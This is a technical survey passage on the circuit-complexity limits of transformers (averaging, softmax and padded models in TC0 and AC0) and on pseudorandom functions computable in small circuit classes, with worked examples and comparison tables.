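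### From non-uniform circuits to exact arithmetic

Merrill and colleagues restrict the network's numbers to fractions whose denominators are powers of two. The largest denominator then serves as the common denominator. For example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 has the denominator 8, whereas 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 has the denominator 30, the product of all three. The sum of n power-of-two fractions with O(log n) bits each therefore also has O(log n) bits. This keeps every vector in the network short enough for look-up tables, and only the sums need threshold gates, which places averaging hard attention in TC0. The circuits are non-uniform because the theorem limits the length of each function's output but not how hard the function is to compute.

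The L-uniform theorem for log-precision transformers does not directly cover averaging hard attention. It describes a head by a function s(hᵢ, hⱼ) of two vectors, but under averaging hard attention the weight of position j also depends on whether some third position has a higher score. Strobl therefore constructs a separate circuit for the head, which computes all the scores, finds the maximum, and replaces every vector with a lower score with zero. It then adds the remaining vectors, counts them, and divides the sum by the count. A machine with logarithmic memory can print each part of this circuit, provided it can also compute the score function within that memory. Combined with the rest of Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, this gives L-uniform TC0 circuits for averaging hard attention at log precision.

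Both theorems concern networks that round their numbers. Chiang removes the rounding and proves that averaging transformers with exact rational arithmetic are in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. The circuit stores each number as an integer numerator and denominator. To add n fractions, it multiplies their denominators, rewrites each fraction over that common denominator and adds the numerators. Constant-depth threshold circuits can do all of this, including multiplying n integers.

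A sum of n fractions can need n times as many bits as one of them, whereas the operations at a single position increase the length by only a constant factor. If the positional encodings have p bits, the numbers after L layers have O(p · n^L) bits, where L is the number of layers, not the complexity class. For 1,000 tokens, p = 10 and two layers, that is on the order of ten million bits per number. The number of bits is polynomial in n because the number of layers is fixed.

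Chiang allows encodings with polynomially many bits, so position i can contribute 2^(−i) if it holds a 1, and a single average can again contain the whole input. The "any language" construction does not apply, because the theorem restricts the function after attention to a feedforward network of fixed size with rational weights. Such a network can only add, multiply by constants and apply ReLU, so it cannot serve as an oracle for an arbitrary language. A uniform bound also requires that uniform circuits can compute the encodings, since arbitrary encodings could carry advice.

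The theorem excludes layer normalisation, which divides by a square root. The square root of a fraction is usually irrational, so a pair of integers cannot represent the result exactly.

Together with earlier work, the theorem nearly settles which regular languages averaging transformers can recognise. Barrington and colleagues proved in 1992 that every regular language is either in ACC0 or complete for NC1. Averaging transformers with suitable encodings recognise every regular language in ACC0, such as parity, but none of the NC1-complete ones unless TC0 = NC1. An example of an NC1-complete regular language is the set of sequences of swaps that return five objects to their original order.

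### Softmax attention at log precision

Merrill and Sabharwal state the result of *The Parallelism Tradeoff* for "any attention function" because a look-up table can hold any similarity function s. The phrase covers softmax and every other pairwise rule, but a rule that depends on all the scores at once, such as averaging hard attention, needs an additional circuit like Strobl's.

The assumption of log precision matters more for softmax than for averaging. For averaging, Merrill and colleagues could use their restrictions on numbers and functions to prove that each vector fits in few bits. Their proof did not extend to softmax, because an exponential can take far more bits to write than its input. The log-precision model avoids this problem by cutting every result down to O(log n) bits.

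With fewer bits, softmax becomes more like hard attention. The smallest positive number in a p-bit floating-point format is about 2^(−2^p), and all smaller weights round to zero. Merrill and Sabharwal deduce that a head storing its weights in this format can attend to at most 2^(2^p) positions, however long the text. For attention spread evenly over the whole input, they put the limit at about 2,048 tokens in an 8-bit format and roughly 10^8 in the standard 16-bit one. Adding the weights may fail at much shorter input lengths, depending on when the machine rounds.

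Softmax can also imitate averaging hard attention exactly. Svete and colleagues proved in 2026 that for every L-uniform family of log-precision transformers with averaging hard attention, there is an L-uniform family of log-precision softmax transformers with the same outputs. The construction lowers the temperature until rounding removes the unwanted weights. In the example with scores (2, 2, 1) and τ = 0.1, the third weight is about 0.00002. If the format keeps ten binary digits after the point, this rounds to 0 and the other two weights round to 1/2, exactly as in averaging hard attention.

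The temperature τ has to fall as n grows, because scores may be fractions such as i/n, and the highest score can then exceed the next by only 1/n. At n = 1,000 and τ = 1, such a gap makes the two weights differ by about 0.1%. A machine with logarithmic memory can compute a suitable temperature for each length. Svete and colleagues leave open whether a fully uniform softmax transformer, with one set of parameters for all lengths, can do the same.

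The lemma is useful for lower bounds because averaging transformers are easier to design by hand. Constructing one that computes a function at log precision also gives a softmax family that computes it. With enough padding, averaging and softmax families are equally powerful.

The following table collects the bounds. All of them are upper bounds except the star-free result, which is exact.

| Attention | Precision | Class | Uniformity | Source |
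|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard, any encodings | Unlimited | AC0 | Non-uniform | Hao and colleagues |
| Unique hard, strict masks, no encodings | Unlimited | Star-free languages, inside AC0 | DLOGTIME-uniform | Yang and colleagues |
| Averaging hard | O(log n), denominators that are powers of two | TC0 | Non-uniform | Merrill and colleagues |
| Averaging hard | O(log n), floating-point | TC0 | L-uniform | Strobl |
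| Averaging hard, no layer normalisation | Exact rational numbers | TC0 | DLOGTIME-uniform | Chiang |
| Softmax | Constant, rounding after every addition | AC0 | L-uniform | London and Kanade |
| Softmax or any pairwise rule | O(log n) | TC0 | L-uniform | Merrill and Sabharwal, *The Parallelism Tradeoff* |
| Softmax | O(log n) | TC0 | DLOGTIME-uniform | Merrill and Sabharwal, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* |
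| Softmax | Polynomial | TC0 | DLOGTIME-uniform | Chiang |

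## When transformers can compute everything in TC0

Constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate every log-precision transformer, but the converse is probably false when the transformer's vectors have constant length, because such a transformer does too little computation. A head computes one score for each pair of positions, and everything else in a layer takes a few operations per position on numbers of O(log n) bits. A forward pass therefore takes about n² steps, ignoring factors of log n. Extra layers and heads multiply this by a constant but don't change the exponent, whereas a TC0 circuit may have n³ or n¹⁰⁰ gates.

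Suppose the input lists, for every pair of v points, whether a line joins them, so that n is about v². For any fixed k, an AC0 circuit can check whether some k points are all joined to one another by using one AND gate for each set of k points. With 1,000 points and k = 10, that takes about 2.6 × 10²³ gates. A transformer with 100 layers of 100 heads computes about 10¹⁶ attention scores on the same input of a million tokens. There are faster methods than checking every set, but the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard satisfiability is, implies that the exponent of v in the running time must keep growing with k. A forward pass takes about v⁴ steps whatever k is, so if the hypothesis is true, no transformer of this kind can solve the problem once k is large enough.

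A transformer can get past this limit if its input includes the circuit, if its vectors grow with n, or if it has blank tokens to compute in.

### A circuit in the prompt

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether transformers can compute everything in TC0, but they proved that for every d, one transformer of depth 2d can read any threshold circuit of depth d, followed by an input x, and output the circuit's value on x. The transformer uses averaging hard attention and encodes position i as the fraction i/n.

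The circuit appears in the input as a string. The circuit for "x₁ or not x₂", for example, is

X X <= 0 &1 >= 10 & &11

Each X stands for an input bit. A gate starts with <= or >=, followed by its threshold in unary, padded with zeros to one digit per argument. Each & begins a pointer, and the number of 1s after it is the index of the node it points to, counting from zero. The first gate tests whether at most zero of its arguments are 1. Its only argument is node 1, which is x₂, so the gate computes "not x₂". The second gate tests whether at least one of node 0 (x₁) and node 2 (the first gate) is 1.

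The opening layers decode this string. Each X token fetches its bit from x, and each & token counts the 1s after it to find its target. Each gate computes the fraction of 1s in its threshold string, which is k/m for a gate with threshold k and m arguments. Two layers then evaluate each level of the circuit. In the first, every & token attends to its target and copies the value there. In the second, every gate attends to its own & tokens and averages their values. If c of the m arguments are 1, the average is c/m, which the gate compares with k/m.

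On the input 00, the first gate's average is 0 and its threshold share is 0, so it outputs 1. The second gate averages 0 and 1 to get 1/2, which equals its threshold share, so it also outputs 1. The stated depth of 2d appears to leave out the opening layers, but there are only a few, and their number does not depend on the input.

This theorem is consistent with the limit on work, because a circuit with n⁵ gates makes the input longer than n⁵ tokens, which gives the transformer at least one position for every gate.

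Merrill and Sabharwal also consider the case where the extra string is advice, which may depend on the length of x but not on x itself. If the advice for length n describes the circuit Cₙ, the transformer can recognise any language in non-uniform TC0, including undecidable ones such as the unary halting language. Polynomially long advice doesn't let it recognise any other languages, because by the upper bound some threshold circuit simulates the transformer on the combined input, and fixing the advice bits as constants leaves a circuit that reads only x.

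Advice gives the transformer a description of the circuit and many more positions to compute in. The theorem does not show whether the extra positions alone would be enough.

### Wider vectors

Li and colleagues leave the input unchanged and let the length of the vectors grow polynomially with n. Constant-depth transformers of this kind compute exactly the functions in non-uniform TC0 when each number has O(log n) bits, and exactly those in non-uniform AC0 when each number has a constant number of bits. The classes are non-uniform because the theorem allows an arbitrary transformer for each input length.

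In the construction, a feedforward layer first moves the bit at position i into coordinate i of its vector. An attention head then gathers all the bits into the vector at the last position. The remaining feedforward layers evaluate the circuit. Each gate has its own coordinate, and the weight matrices encode the wires.

A feedforward layer can imitate a threshold gate because, for any whole number a,

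ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 1) = 1 if a > 0, and 0 otherwise

The layer tests whether at least four of the bits in 110011 are ones by adding the bits and subtracting 3. This gives a = 1, and ReLU(1) − ReLU(0) = 1. The sum can be as large as n, so the numbers need about log n bits. With constant precision, the sum stops growing at the largest number in the format, but the layer can still detect whether any of the bits is 1. It can therefore compute OR gates, and also AND gates, since an AND is the negation of an OR of negated inputs.

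At constant precision, a head can't gather the bits by averaging, because a weight of 1/n would round to zero. Li and colleagues use the rounding rule to avoid this. If every score is B, the largest number in the format, then each exponential rounds to B, and so does their sum, so every position gets the weight B/B = 1. The head then adds up the vectors instead of averaging them, and the bits don't interfere because each has its own coordinate.

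This transformer uses attention only to gather the input at one position, which does the rest of the computation. Its vectors also have more coordinates than the text has tokens. Svete and colleagues find wide models less interesting than padded ones because padding spreads the work over many positions and allows one set of parameters for all lengths. They call it an open question how far width can replace padding. The theorem on polynomial width answers this question only for non-uniform families.

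### Blank tokens as working space

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that fully uniform transformers with averaging hard attention, log precision and polynomially many blank tokens recognise exactly the languages in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. The transformers don't need to be given a description of the circuit. The result answered a question that Pfau, Merrill and Bowman raised in 2024, when nobody knew whether padded transformers could compute even all of AC0.

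The upper bound for ordinary transformers also holds with n^k blank tokens appended to the input. The padded length is still polynomial in n, so a circuit whose size is polynomial in the padded length also has size polynomial in n.

The lower bound uses first-order logic with majority quantifiers, which defines uniform TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal choose a version with a quantifier M² over pairs of positions. The formula M²(i, j) P(i, j) is true if P holds for a majority of all pairs. Barrington, Immerman and Straubing had shown that with this quantifier the logic does not need a separate operation for looking up the binary digits of a position. That operation had been the obstacle in earlier attempts to build a transformer for all of TC0.

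If a formula has k variables, there are n^k ways to assign positions to them, and the transformer gets one blank token for each assignment. Each token stores the truth value of every part of the formula under its assignment. The transformer computes these values from the innermost parts of the formula outwards, one level per layer.

Each token must first compute which assignment it represents. If the blank tokens are numbered 0, 1, 2, …, the base-n digits of a token's number give the values of its variables, and a few layers can compute these digits by division with remainder. The network represents a whole number z by a vector of fixed length in the direction of (z, 1). The inner product of two such vectors is largest when the numbers are equal, so a token that stores i can attend to exactly the positions or tokens labelled i. This representation also suits the fractions that attention produces.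 For example, (3/8, 1/8) points in the same direction as (3, 1), so layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a fixed length, turns (3/8, 1/8) into the representation of 3.

The formula below has two variables. It is true if most positions have a b somewhere after them:

M i. ∃j (b(j) ∧ i < j)

(To write the outer quantifier as M²(i, j), we let it range over j as well. The part inside no longer depends on j at that stage, so every i simply counts n times.)

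On the string abab, n is 4 and the transformer gets 16 blank tokens. Tokens are numbered from 0 and positions from 1, so token 7, which is 1 · 4 + 3, stands for i = 2 and j = 4. Each token attends to position j and copies the symbol there. Its feedforward network then checks whether that symbol is b and whether i < j. The table shows the result for each token.

| | j = 1 (a) | j = 2 (b) | j = 3 (a) | j = 4 (b) | Average of the row | ∃j |
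|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | true |
| i = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | true |
| i = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | true |
| i = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

To evaluate ∃j, every token attends to the tokens with the same i. The four tokens in that row tie for the highest score, so the head returns the average of their values. If the row contains a 1, the average is at least 1/n, so the network compares it with 1/(2n), which is 1/8 here. For a "for all" quantifier, it would compare the average with 1 − 1/(2n). All four tokens in a row compute the same result and store it.

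For the outer quantifier, every token attends to all 16 tokens. Twelve of them store "true", so the average is 3/4. The network accepts because this is more than 1/2. On abaa, only the first row would be true, so the average would be 1/4 and the network would reject.

With more variables, a head that evaluates a quantifier over j attends to the tokens that agree with the current token on every variable except j. The number of layers depends on how deeply the formula nests, and the formula is the same for every input length, so one transformer with fixed parameters works for all n. But the padding grows quickly, and a formula with three variables needs a billion blank tokens for a 1,000-token input.

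The construction lets every token read every other, but in models that generate text, tokens cannot read later ones. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore use more blank tokens to repeat the whole sequence once for each layer. In each layer, the tokens of one copy read the previous copy, all of which comes before them. Since the number of layers is constant, the padding grows only by a constant factor. The transformer needs no positional encoding because it can compute positions from the causal mask.

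By this theorem, a single forward pass with enough padding can compute any function in uniform TC0, including any pseudorandom function that is in the class when the key is part of the input. Even with padding, a fixed-depth transformer cannot compute functions outside TC0, but a different architecture might. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) shows that padded hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers, can express every problem in NC1.

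### Softmax attention, precision and width

London and Kanade proved similar equivalences for softmax-attention transformers with vectors of logarithmic length and polynomially many blank tokens. L-uniform families of these transformers compute exactly L-uniform TC0 at log precision and exactly L-uniform AC0 at constant precision. Both results also hold with non-uniform families and non-uniform circuits.

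Their transformer evaluates a circuit in much the same way as the transformer that reads a circuit in its prompt. One layer copies values along the wires, and another combines them at the gates. But the circuit's description is in the positional encodings instead of the input, so the family needs different encodings for each input length, whereas the transformer that evaluates formulas has the formula built into its fixed weights.

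A wire has to copy the value of exactly one token, but softmax normally gives every token some weight. London and Kanade, and Li and colleagues, both solve this with arithmetic that rounds after every addition and caps results at the largest number, B, and the smallest, −B. Each token's code is its number in binary, with −1 in place of 0. The head compares two codes digit by digit. It adds B to the score if the digits agree and subtracts B if they differ, then subtracts B again before moving to the next digit.

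If the first digits agree, the score rises from 0 to B and falls back to 0. If they differ, it falls to −B. A later agreement raises it only to 0, and the next subtraction returns it to −B. The final score is therefore 0 if the codes are identical and −B otherwise. The exponential of 0 is 1, and the exponential of −B rounds to 0, so all the weight goes to the one token with the matching code. This works with a constant number of bits, but the codes need about log n coordinates.

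Svete and colleagues showed that with log precision two coordinates are enough. A token that must read position t stores the unit vector (√(1/t), √(1 − 1/t)). The inner product of two such vectors is again largest when they match, and O(log n) bits keep it far enough above the next-largest values after rounding. Together with upper bounds for polynomial width, this result settles nearly every combination of precision and width. The table gives their results for transformers of constant depth with polynomial padding.

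| Bits per number | Length of the vectors | Transformers | Exact class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Any | Not known |
| Constant | From log n to any polynomial | L-uniform, averaging or softmax | L-uniform AC0 |
| From log n to any polynomial | Constant | Fully uniform, averaging | DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 |
| From log n to any polynomial | From constant to any polynomial | L-uniform, averaging or softmax | L-uniform TC0 |

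The third row is Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem. In the first row, a vector has too few bits to give each position its own code. In the other rows, whether the class is AC0 or TC0 depends on the precision, and longer vectors don't enlarge it.

### The gap for transformers without padding

For non-uniform families, a counting argument proves that ordinary transformers cannot compute everything in TC0. The first 5 log n bits of the input have n⁵ possible values, so 2 to the power n⁵ functions depend only on those bits. Circuits with n⁴ gates of fan-in two can compute only 2 to the power n⁴ log n functions, up to a constant factor in the exponent, so for large n some of the functions need more than n⁴ such gates. A lookup table with about n⁵ gates computes any of them in depth 3, so a language built from these hard functions is in non-uniform AC0, and hence in non-uniform TC0.

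For large n, circuits of fan-in two with fewer than n³ gates can simulate any unpadded transformer that has vectors of at most logarithmic length and fixed-point numbers of O(log n) bits, even if its weights are arbitrary. Such a transformer therefore cannot recognise this language. Li and colleagues state the general result that, for any precision up to O(log n), transformers with vectors of logarithmic length are strictly weaker than those with vectors of polynomial length.

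London and Kanade nevertheless report that they could prove a gap between padded and unpadded transformers only at constant precision. They attribute the difficulty at log precision to the lack of strong lower bounds for TC0. The counting argument doesn't require such bounds, because it proves that a hard function exists without identifying one. But it doesn't help with uniform families, because it gives no simple algorithm for constructing the tables, and searching for a hard function takes far more than logarithmic memory.

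For uniform families, the gap is a conjecture, which Svete and colleagues published in 2026. They conjecture that, under any chosen uniformity condition, unpadded transformers with constant-length vectors and O(log n) bits per number cannot simulate some TC0 circuits that satisfy the same condition, unless the size hierarchy for uniform TC0 collapses. A collapse would mean that a single power of n, such as n²⁰, bounds the number of gates needed for every language in the class, up to a constant factor. The circuit depth and the constant factor could still differ between languages.

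The assumption that no collapse occurs is plausible. For DLOGTIME-uniform circuits, a collapse would contradict the exponential time hypothesis, because an ordinary computer could then find k mutually joined points in a graph of v points in time bounded by the same power of v for every k. AC0 circuits, which lack threshold gates, require no such hypothesis, because Rossman proved in 2008 that they need more than v^(k/4) gates to solve this problem, whatever their constant depth.

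Known lower bounds for threshold circuits are much weaker. The best ones London and Kanade cite show that some functions need n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires at depth d, for some constant c greater than 1. This is less than n², and they estimate that a circuit simulating attention between all pairs of tokens has at least on the order of n² wires.

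## Pseudorandom functions in small circuit classes

A padded transformer can compute every function in uniform TC0, so it can compute a pseudorandom function if that class contains one. Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist, and a proof would imply P ≠ NP. Cryptographers instead prove that a particular function is pseudorandom if some well-studied problem is hard, and several functions with such proofs have constant-depth threshold circuits.

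### The distinguishing game

A pseudorandom function, or PRF, is a family of functions fₖ with one member for each key k. An efficient algorithm can compute fₖ(x) from k and x. The definition of security is a game in which an adversary sends inputs, called queries, to a black box and receives the answers. In one version of the game the box holds fₖ for a random key k. In the other it holds a truly random function R, which tosses a fresh coin for every new input and repeats its answer when an input recurs. The adversary may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, and finally outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is

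| Pr[output 1 with fₖ] − Pr[output 1 with R] |

The family is pseudorandom if every polynomial-time adversary has a negligible advantage. A quantity is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial (Goldwasser, *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*).

For example, let k and x be strings of n bits, and let fₖ(x) be the parity of the bits of x at the positions where k has a 1. An adversary can query two random strings x and y and their bitwise XOR, x ⊕ y. The sum of the three answers is always even, whereas for a random function it is even half the time. Three queries therefore give an advantage of about 1/2, so this family is not pseudorandom.

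A random function on 128-bit inputs is a table of 2^128 bits, whereas a PRF's key might have only 128 bits. An adversary with unlimited time could tell the two apart by trying every key, so the definition limits the adversary's running time.

A pseudorandom generator is simpler than a PRF. It stretches a short random seed into a longer string, which the adversary sees once, without making queries. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in the 1980s how to build a PRF from any generator G that doubles the length of its seed. G₀ and G₁ denote the two halves of G's output. The PRF reads its input bit by bit and applies G₀ to the current seed if the bit is 0 and G₁ if it is 1. Starting from the seed s, it returns G₁(G₁(G₀(s))) on the input 011. These steps happen one after another, so the circuit's depth grows with the length of the input even if G has constant depth.

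A weak PRF needs to be secure only when the adversary sees its values at random inputs. Cryptographers call an ordinary PRF "strong" when the difference matters. If we change a secure PRF so that it outputs 0 on the all-zero input under every key, an adversary can distinguish it from a random function by querying that input, but it remains a weak PRF because random inputs almost never include that string. Ball, Ducros and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Pseudorandom Functions in AC0[2] in the Bounded-Query Setting*, point out this flaw in an earlier candidate for a weak PRF.

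Ball and colleagues call a PRF with κ-bit keys subexponentially secure if, for some constant c > 0, every adversary running in time T = 2^(κ^c) has an advantage of at most 1/T. Polynomial security is weaker, since a function can have it even if an attack breaks the function in quasipolynomial time, such as κ^(log κ). With a key of 2^20 bits, about a million, that attack takes 2^400 steps, while subexponential security with c = 1/2 covers adversaries that run for 2^1024 steps.

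### Naor and Reingold's function

Naor and Reingold, in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, gave the first PRFs in TC0 with a proof of security from standard assumptions. They announced them in 1997 and published the full paper in 2004. One of them uses two large primes P and Q, where Q divides P − 1, and a number g whose powers modulo P repeat after exactly Q steps. The key consists of random numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ modulo Q. The value on an n-bit input x is

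f(x) = g^(a₀ · ∏ aᵢ) mod P

where the product includes aᵢ only if xᵢ = 1. (To get random-looking bits instead of a random-looking power of g, one hashes the result.)

In this example, P = 23, Q = 11 and g = 2, and the key is a₀ = 3, a₁ = 5, a₂ = 7 and a₃ = 2.

| Input | Exponent modulo 11 | Output modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 8 |
| 100 | 3 · 5 = 15, or 4 | 16 |
| 010 | 3 · 7 = 21, or 10 | 12 |
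| 110 | 3 · 5 · 7 = 105, or 6 | 18 |
| 101 | 3 · 5 · 2 = 30, or 8 | 3 |

An adversary who could see the exponents would win easily, because the exponents for 000 and 110 always have the same product as those for 100 and 010. In this example, 3 · 6 and 4 · 10 both leave remainder 7 modulo 11. But the adversary sees only powers of g. If h is the output on 000, the outputs on 100, 010 and 110 are h^a₁, h^a₂ and h^(a₁a₂).

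The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, or DDH, is that no efficient algorithm given g, g^a and g^b for random a and b has more than a negligible advantage in distinguishing g^(ab) from g^c, where c is random and unrelated to a and b. Naor and Reingold prove that their function is pseudorandom if and only if this assumption holds. The restriction on g matters because if every nonzero number modulo P were a power of g, a quick test on g^x would reveal whether x is even. This would help distinguish g^(ab) from g^c, since ab is even three quarters of the time and c only half the time.

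The construction resembles the one from a pseudorandom generator. Each input bit either leaves the current value h unchanged or replaces it with h^aᵢ, and under DDH the pair (h, h^aᵢ) looks like two unrelated random values. These steps have to happen in sequence with a general pseudorandom generator, but here they can be combined into a single exponentiation, because raising a number to the power a and then to the power b is the same as raising it to the power ab.

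### Evaluating it in constant depth

The usual way to compute a large power is to square repeatedly, which takes one step per bit of the exponent. Naor and Reingold avoid the repeated squaring by storing the powers h, h², h⁴, h⁸, … modulo P as part of the key, where h = g^a₀. A circuit then computes two products. First it multiplies the selected numbers aᵢ and takes the remainder modulo Q to get an exponent e. Then it multiplies the stored powers for the 1s in e's binary form and takes the remainder modulo P.

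In the toy example h is 8, and the stored powers are 8, 18, 2 and 4. For the input 101, e = 5 · 2 = 10, which is 1010 in binary, so the circuit multiplies 18 and 4. The product is 72, which is 3 modulo 23, as in the table above.

Both steps multiply many numbers together. Threshold circuits can do this in constant depth by working with remainders modulo small primes. Modulo 7, for instance, every nonzero remainder is a power of 3, so a small table of exponents can turn multiplication into addition. To find 3 · 4 · 6 modulo 7, the circuit looks up the exponents in 3 ≡ 3¹, 4 ≡ 3⁴ and 6 ≡ 3³, and adds them to get 8. Since 3⁶ leaves remainder 1, 3⁸ leaves the same remainder as 3², which is 2, matching the remainder of the true product, 72. With enough small primes in parallel, the remainders determine the whole product.

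The hard part was converting the remainders back into binary with circuits that a very simple machine can describe. Earlier constructions needed a machine with more time or memory. In 2002, Hesse, Allender and Barrington gave DLOGTIME-uniform circuits for multiplication and for division with remainder. Therefore, if the key includes the stored powers, the evaluation map from the key and x to f(x) is in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0.

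That condition is essential because nobody knows how to compute the stored powers from the short key in constant depth. Storing them doesn't weaken security, since the adversary never sees the key and the answers it receives are the same either way. But it makes the key longer. With a 2,048-bit P and a 256-bit Q, the table of 256 powers takes up 64 kilobytes.

A second function in the paper relies on factoring. It works modulo N, the product of two secret primes that each leave the remainder 3 when divided by 4. The key has a pair of numbers for each input position, and the input bit at that position selects one of them. The function raises a base to the product of the selected numbers, then outputs a single bit, the parity of a secret selection of the result's binary digits. Breaking it is at least as hard as factoring such an N. Naor, Reingold and Rosen (2001), in *Pseudo-Random Functions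 and Factoring*, extended it to outputs as long as the input, using a constant number of modular multiplications per output bit.

### Lattices: rounding instead of noise

A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions, and finding a short vector in one appears to be hard. Cryptographers usually rely on a related problem called learning with errors, or LWE. In LWE, a secret vector s contains n numbers modulo q. Each sample is a random vector a together with the inner product of a and s, to which a small random error is added modulo q. The task is to distinguish these samples from random numbers. Without the errors, linear algebra would quickly reveal s.

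A PRF must give the same answer whenever the same input recurs, so it can't add fresh errors each time. *Pseudorandom Functions and Lattices* (Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen, 2011) replaces the errors with rounding. Suppose q = 16, s = (3, 5) and a = (2, 7), and we round to four levels, 0 to 3. The inner product is 41, or 9 modulo 16. Dividing by 4 gives 2.25, which rounds to 2. An error of −1 would change the 9 to 8, which also gives 2. When the gaps between levels are much wider than the errors, the rounded values with and without errors almost always agree, so the rounded samples are as hard to distinguish from random as the noisy ones.

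Their PRF combines rounding with a product like Naor and Reingold's. The key holds a vector a and a matrix Sᵢ for each input position, and the function multiplies a by the matrices for which xᵢ = 1 and rounds the result. The security proof uses a hypothetical variant with an error added after every multiplication and shows that rounding removes all the errors. Later multiplications enlarge earlier errors, so for k-bit inputs the proof requires q to exceed n^(Ω(k)), though q still has only polynomially many bits. Another version replaces the matrices with elements of a commutative ring and relies on ring-LWE, the corresponding problem for that ring. With a preprocessed key, this version is in TC0.

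*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, November 2026) removed the need for such large numbers, but only for a weak PRF. The input is a random matrix M with entries modulo a prime q, and the key is a vector s. The function computes v = Ms modulo q, mixes the entries of v using a fixed integer matrix T, divides each resulting entry by q, rounds down, and sums the rounded entries modulo q.

For q = 3 and vectors of length three, T turns v into (v₁ + v₃, v₂ − v₁ + v₃, v₃ − v₂). If v = (2, 1, 2), T gives (4, 1, 1). Dividing each entry by 3 and rounding down gives (1, 0, 0), so the output is 1.

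Qian proves that an efficient quantum algorithm for distinguishing the function's outputs at random inputs from random values would yield one for solving lattice problems in the worst case. All the numbers have O(log n) bits, so TC0 circuits can evaluate the function from the plain key without stored powers. The prime q is the same for any polynomial number of examples the adversary sees. It grows like the 64th power of the security parameter, although Qian expects a finer analysis could reduce it.

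The function is not a strong PRF. If M is the all-zero matrix, the output is 0 for every key, so a single chosen query almost always distinguishes the function from a random one.

*Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (Ding, Jain and Komargodski, August 2026) gives a general method for turning weak PRFs into strong ones. It uses a tree in which the weak PRF's output at one level becomes its key at the next. The secret key also contains a list of random inputs for each level, and each part of x selects one entry from a list. The adversary can therefore choose which entries the tree uses, but the weak PRF receives only random inputs.

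The keys shrink from λ bits to √λ, then to the fourth root of λ, and so on, so each level needs about half the depth of the one before. The total depth stays proportional to log λ, so the strong PRF is in NC1 whenever the weak one is. But the number of levels grows very slowly with λ. In the paper's outline it is log log log λ, which is 3 when λ = 2^256. The method therefore doesn't keep circuits at constant depth or turn Qian's function into a strong PRF in TC0.

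### How safe the assumptions are

| Hard problem | Type of PRF | Class | Efficient quantum attack known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDH | Strong | TC0, with stored powers | Yes | Naor and Reingold |
| Factoring | Strong | TC0, with stored powers | Yes | Naor and Reingold |
| Ring-LWE with very small relative errors | Strong | TC0, with a preprocessed key | No | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Worst-case lattice problems | Weak | TC0, with the plain key | No | Qian |
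| LWE with larger relative errors | Strong | NC1 | No | Ding and colleagues |
| Learning parity with noise (LPN), a version of LWE with bits | Strong | NC1 | No | Ding and colleagues |
| Computational Diffie–Hellman | Strong | NC1 | Yes | Ding and colleagues |

All of these problems were only conjectured to be hard in late 2026. Proving that any of them is hard would imply P ≠ NP. Ding and colleagues in August and Qian in November both assumed that their problems were hard. The assumptions are about how running times grow as numbers get longer, so factoring a number of any particular length does not refute them.

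Known quantum algorithms can efficiently solve the number-theoretic problems but not the lattice ones. Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer can factor and compute discrete logarithms in polynomial time. An adversary with such a computer could break Naor and Reingold's first function with four queries, 000, 100, 010 and 110. The discrete logarithm of the second answer to the base of the first is a₁, and raising the third answer to the power a₁ gives the fourth. The security proofs for the number-theoretic functions therefore apply only to adversaries with ordinary computers.

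In 2011, Banerjee and colleagues described their PRFs as the first low-depth ones with no known efficient quantum attack. The best attacks they cite on LWE take roughly 2^(n/log(1/α)) time, where α is the size of the errors relative to the modulus q. A large modulus makes α tiny and these attacks faster, which is one reason to want constructions with small moduli.

DDH is also a stronger assumption than its computational version, which is that nobody can calculate g^(ab) from g^a and g^b. Naor and Reingold mention groups in which DDH fails although the computational version still seems to hold. But they also show that for any fixed P and Q, random instances of the DDH problem are as hard as the worst ones, and they cite a proof by Shoup that no efficient algorithm can solve the problem without exploiting how the group represents its elements.

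### What AC0 can hold

AC0 circuits cannot compute a PRF with subexponential security. Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved this by writing a function with outputs 1 and −1 as a weighted sum of parities, one for each set S of input positions. The weights f̂(S) are its Fourier coefficients, and their squares add up to 1. Xu, in *Separating Circuits*, gives the bound for a circuit of depth d and size M in the form

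Σ f̂(S)² ≤ 2M · 2^(−k/O(log M)^(d−1))

where the sum runs over all sets of at least k positions. For circuits of polynomial size, nearly all the weight therefore lies on sets of polylogarithmic size, meaning at most some fixed power of log n. There are only quasipolynomially many such sets.

An adversary can estimate these coefficients from random examples, add up the corresponding parities weighted by the estimates, and predict further values from the sign of the total. Most predictions are correct for an AC0 function, but only about half are for a random function. The attack takes quasipolynomial time, and because it needs only random examples, it also breaks weak PRFs.

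Ball and colleagues note that two chosen queries are enough for a constant advantage. The Fourier bound implies that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the output of an AC0 function with probability at most polylog(n)/n. For a random function this probability is 1/2, so the adversary can distinguish the two cases by checking whether the two answers differ.

Yet AC0 can contain PRFs that are secure against polynomial time, if we make their inputs much shorter than n. Suppose TC0 contains a PRF with m-bit keys and inputs that is secure against time 2^(m^c), and set m = (log n)^(2/c). Then

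2^(m^c) = 2^((log n)²) = n^(log n)

which eventually exceeds every polynomial in n. So no adversary running in time polynomial in n can break the PRF. Its threshold circuit is tiny, because a polynomial in m is only polylogarithmic in n.

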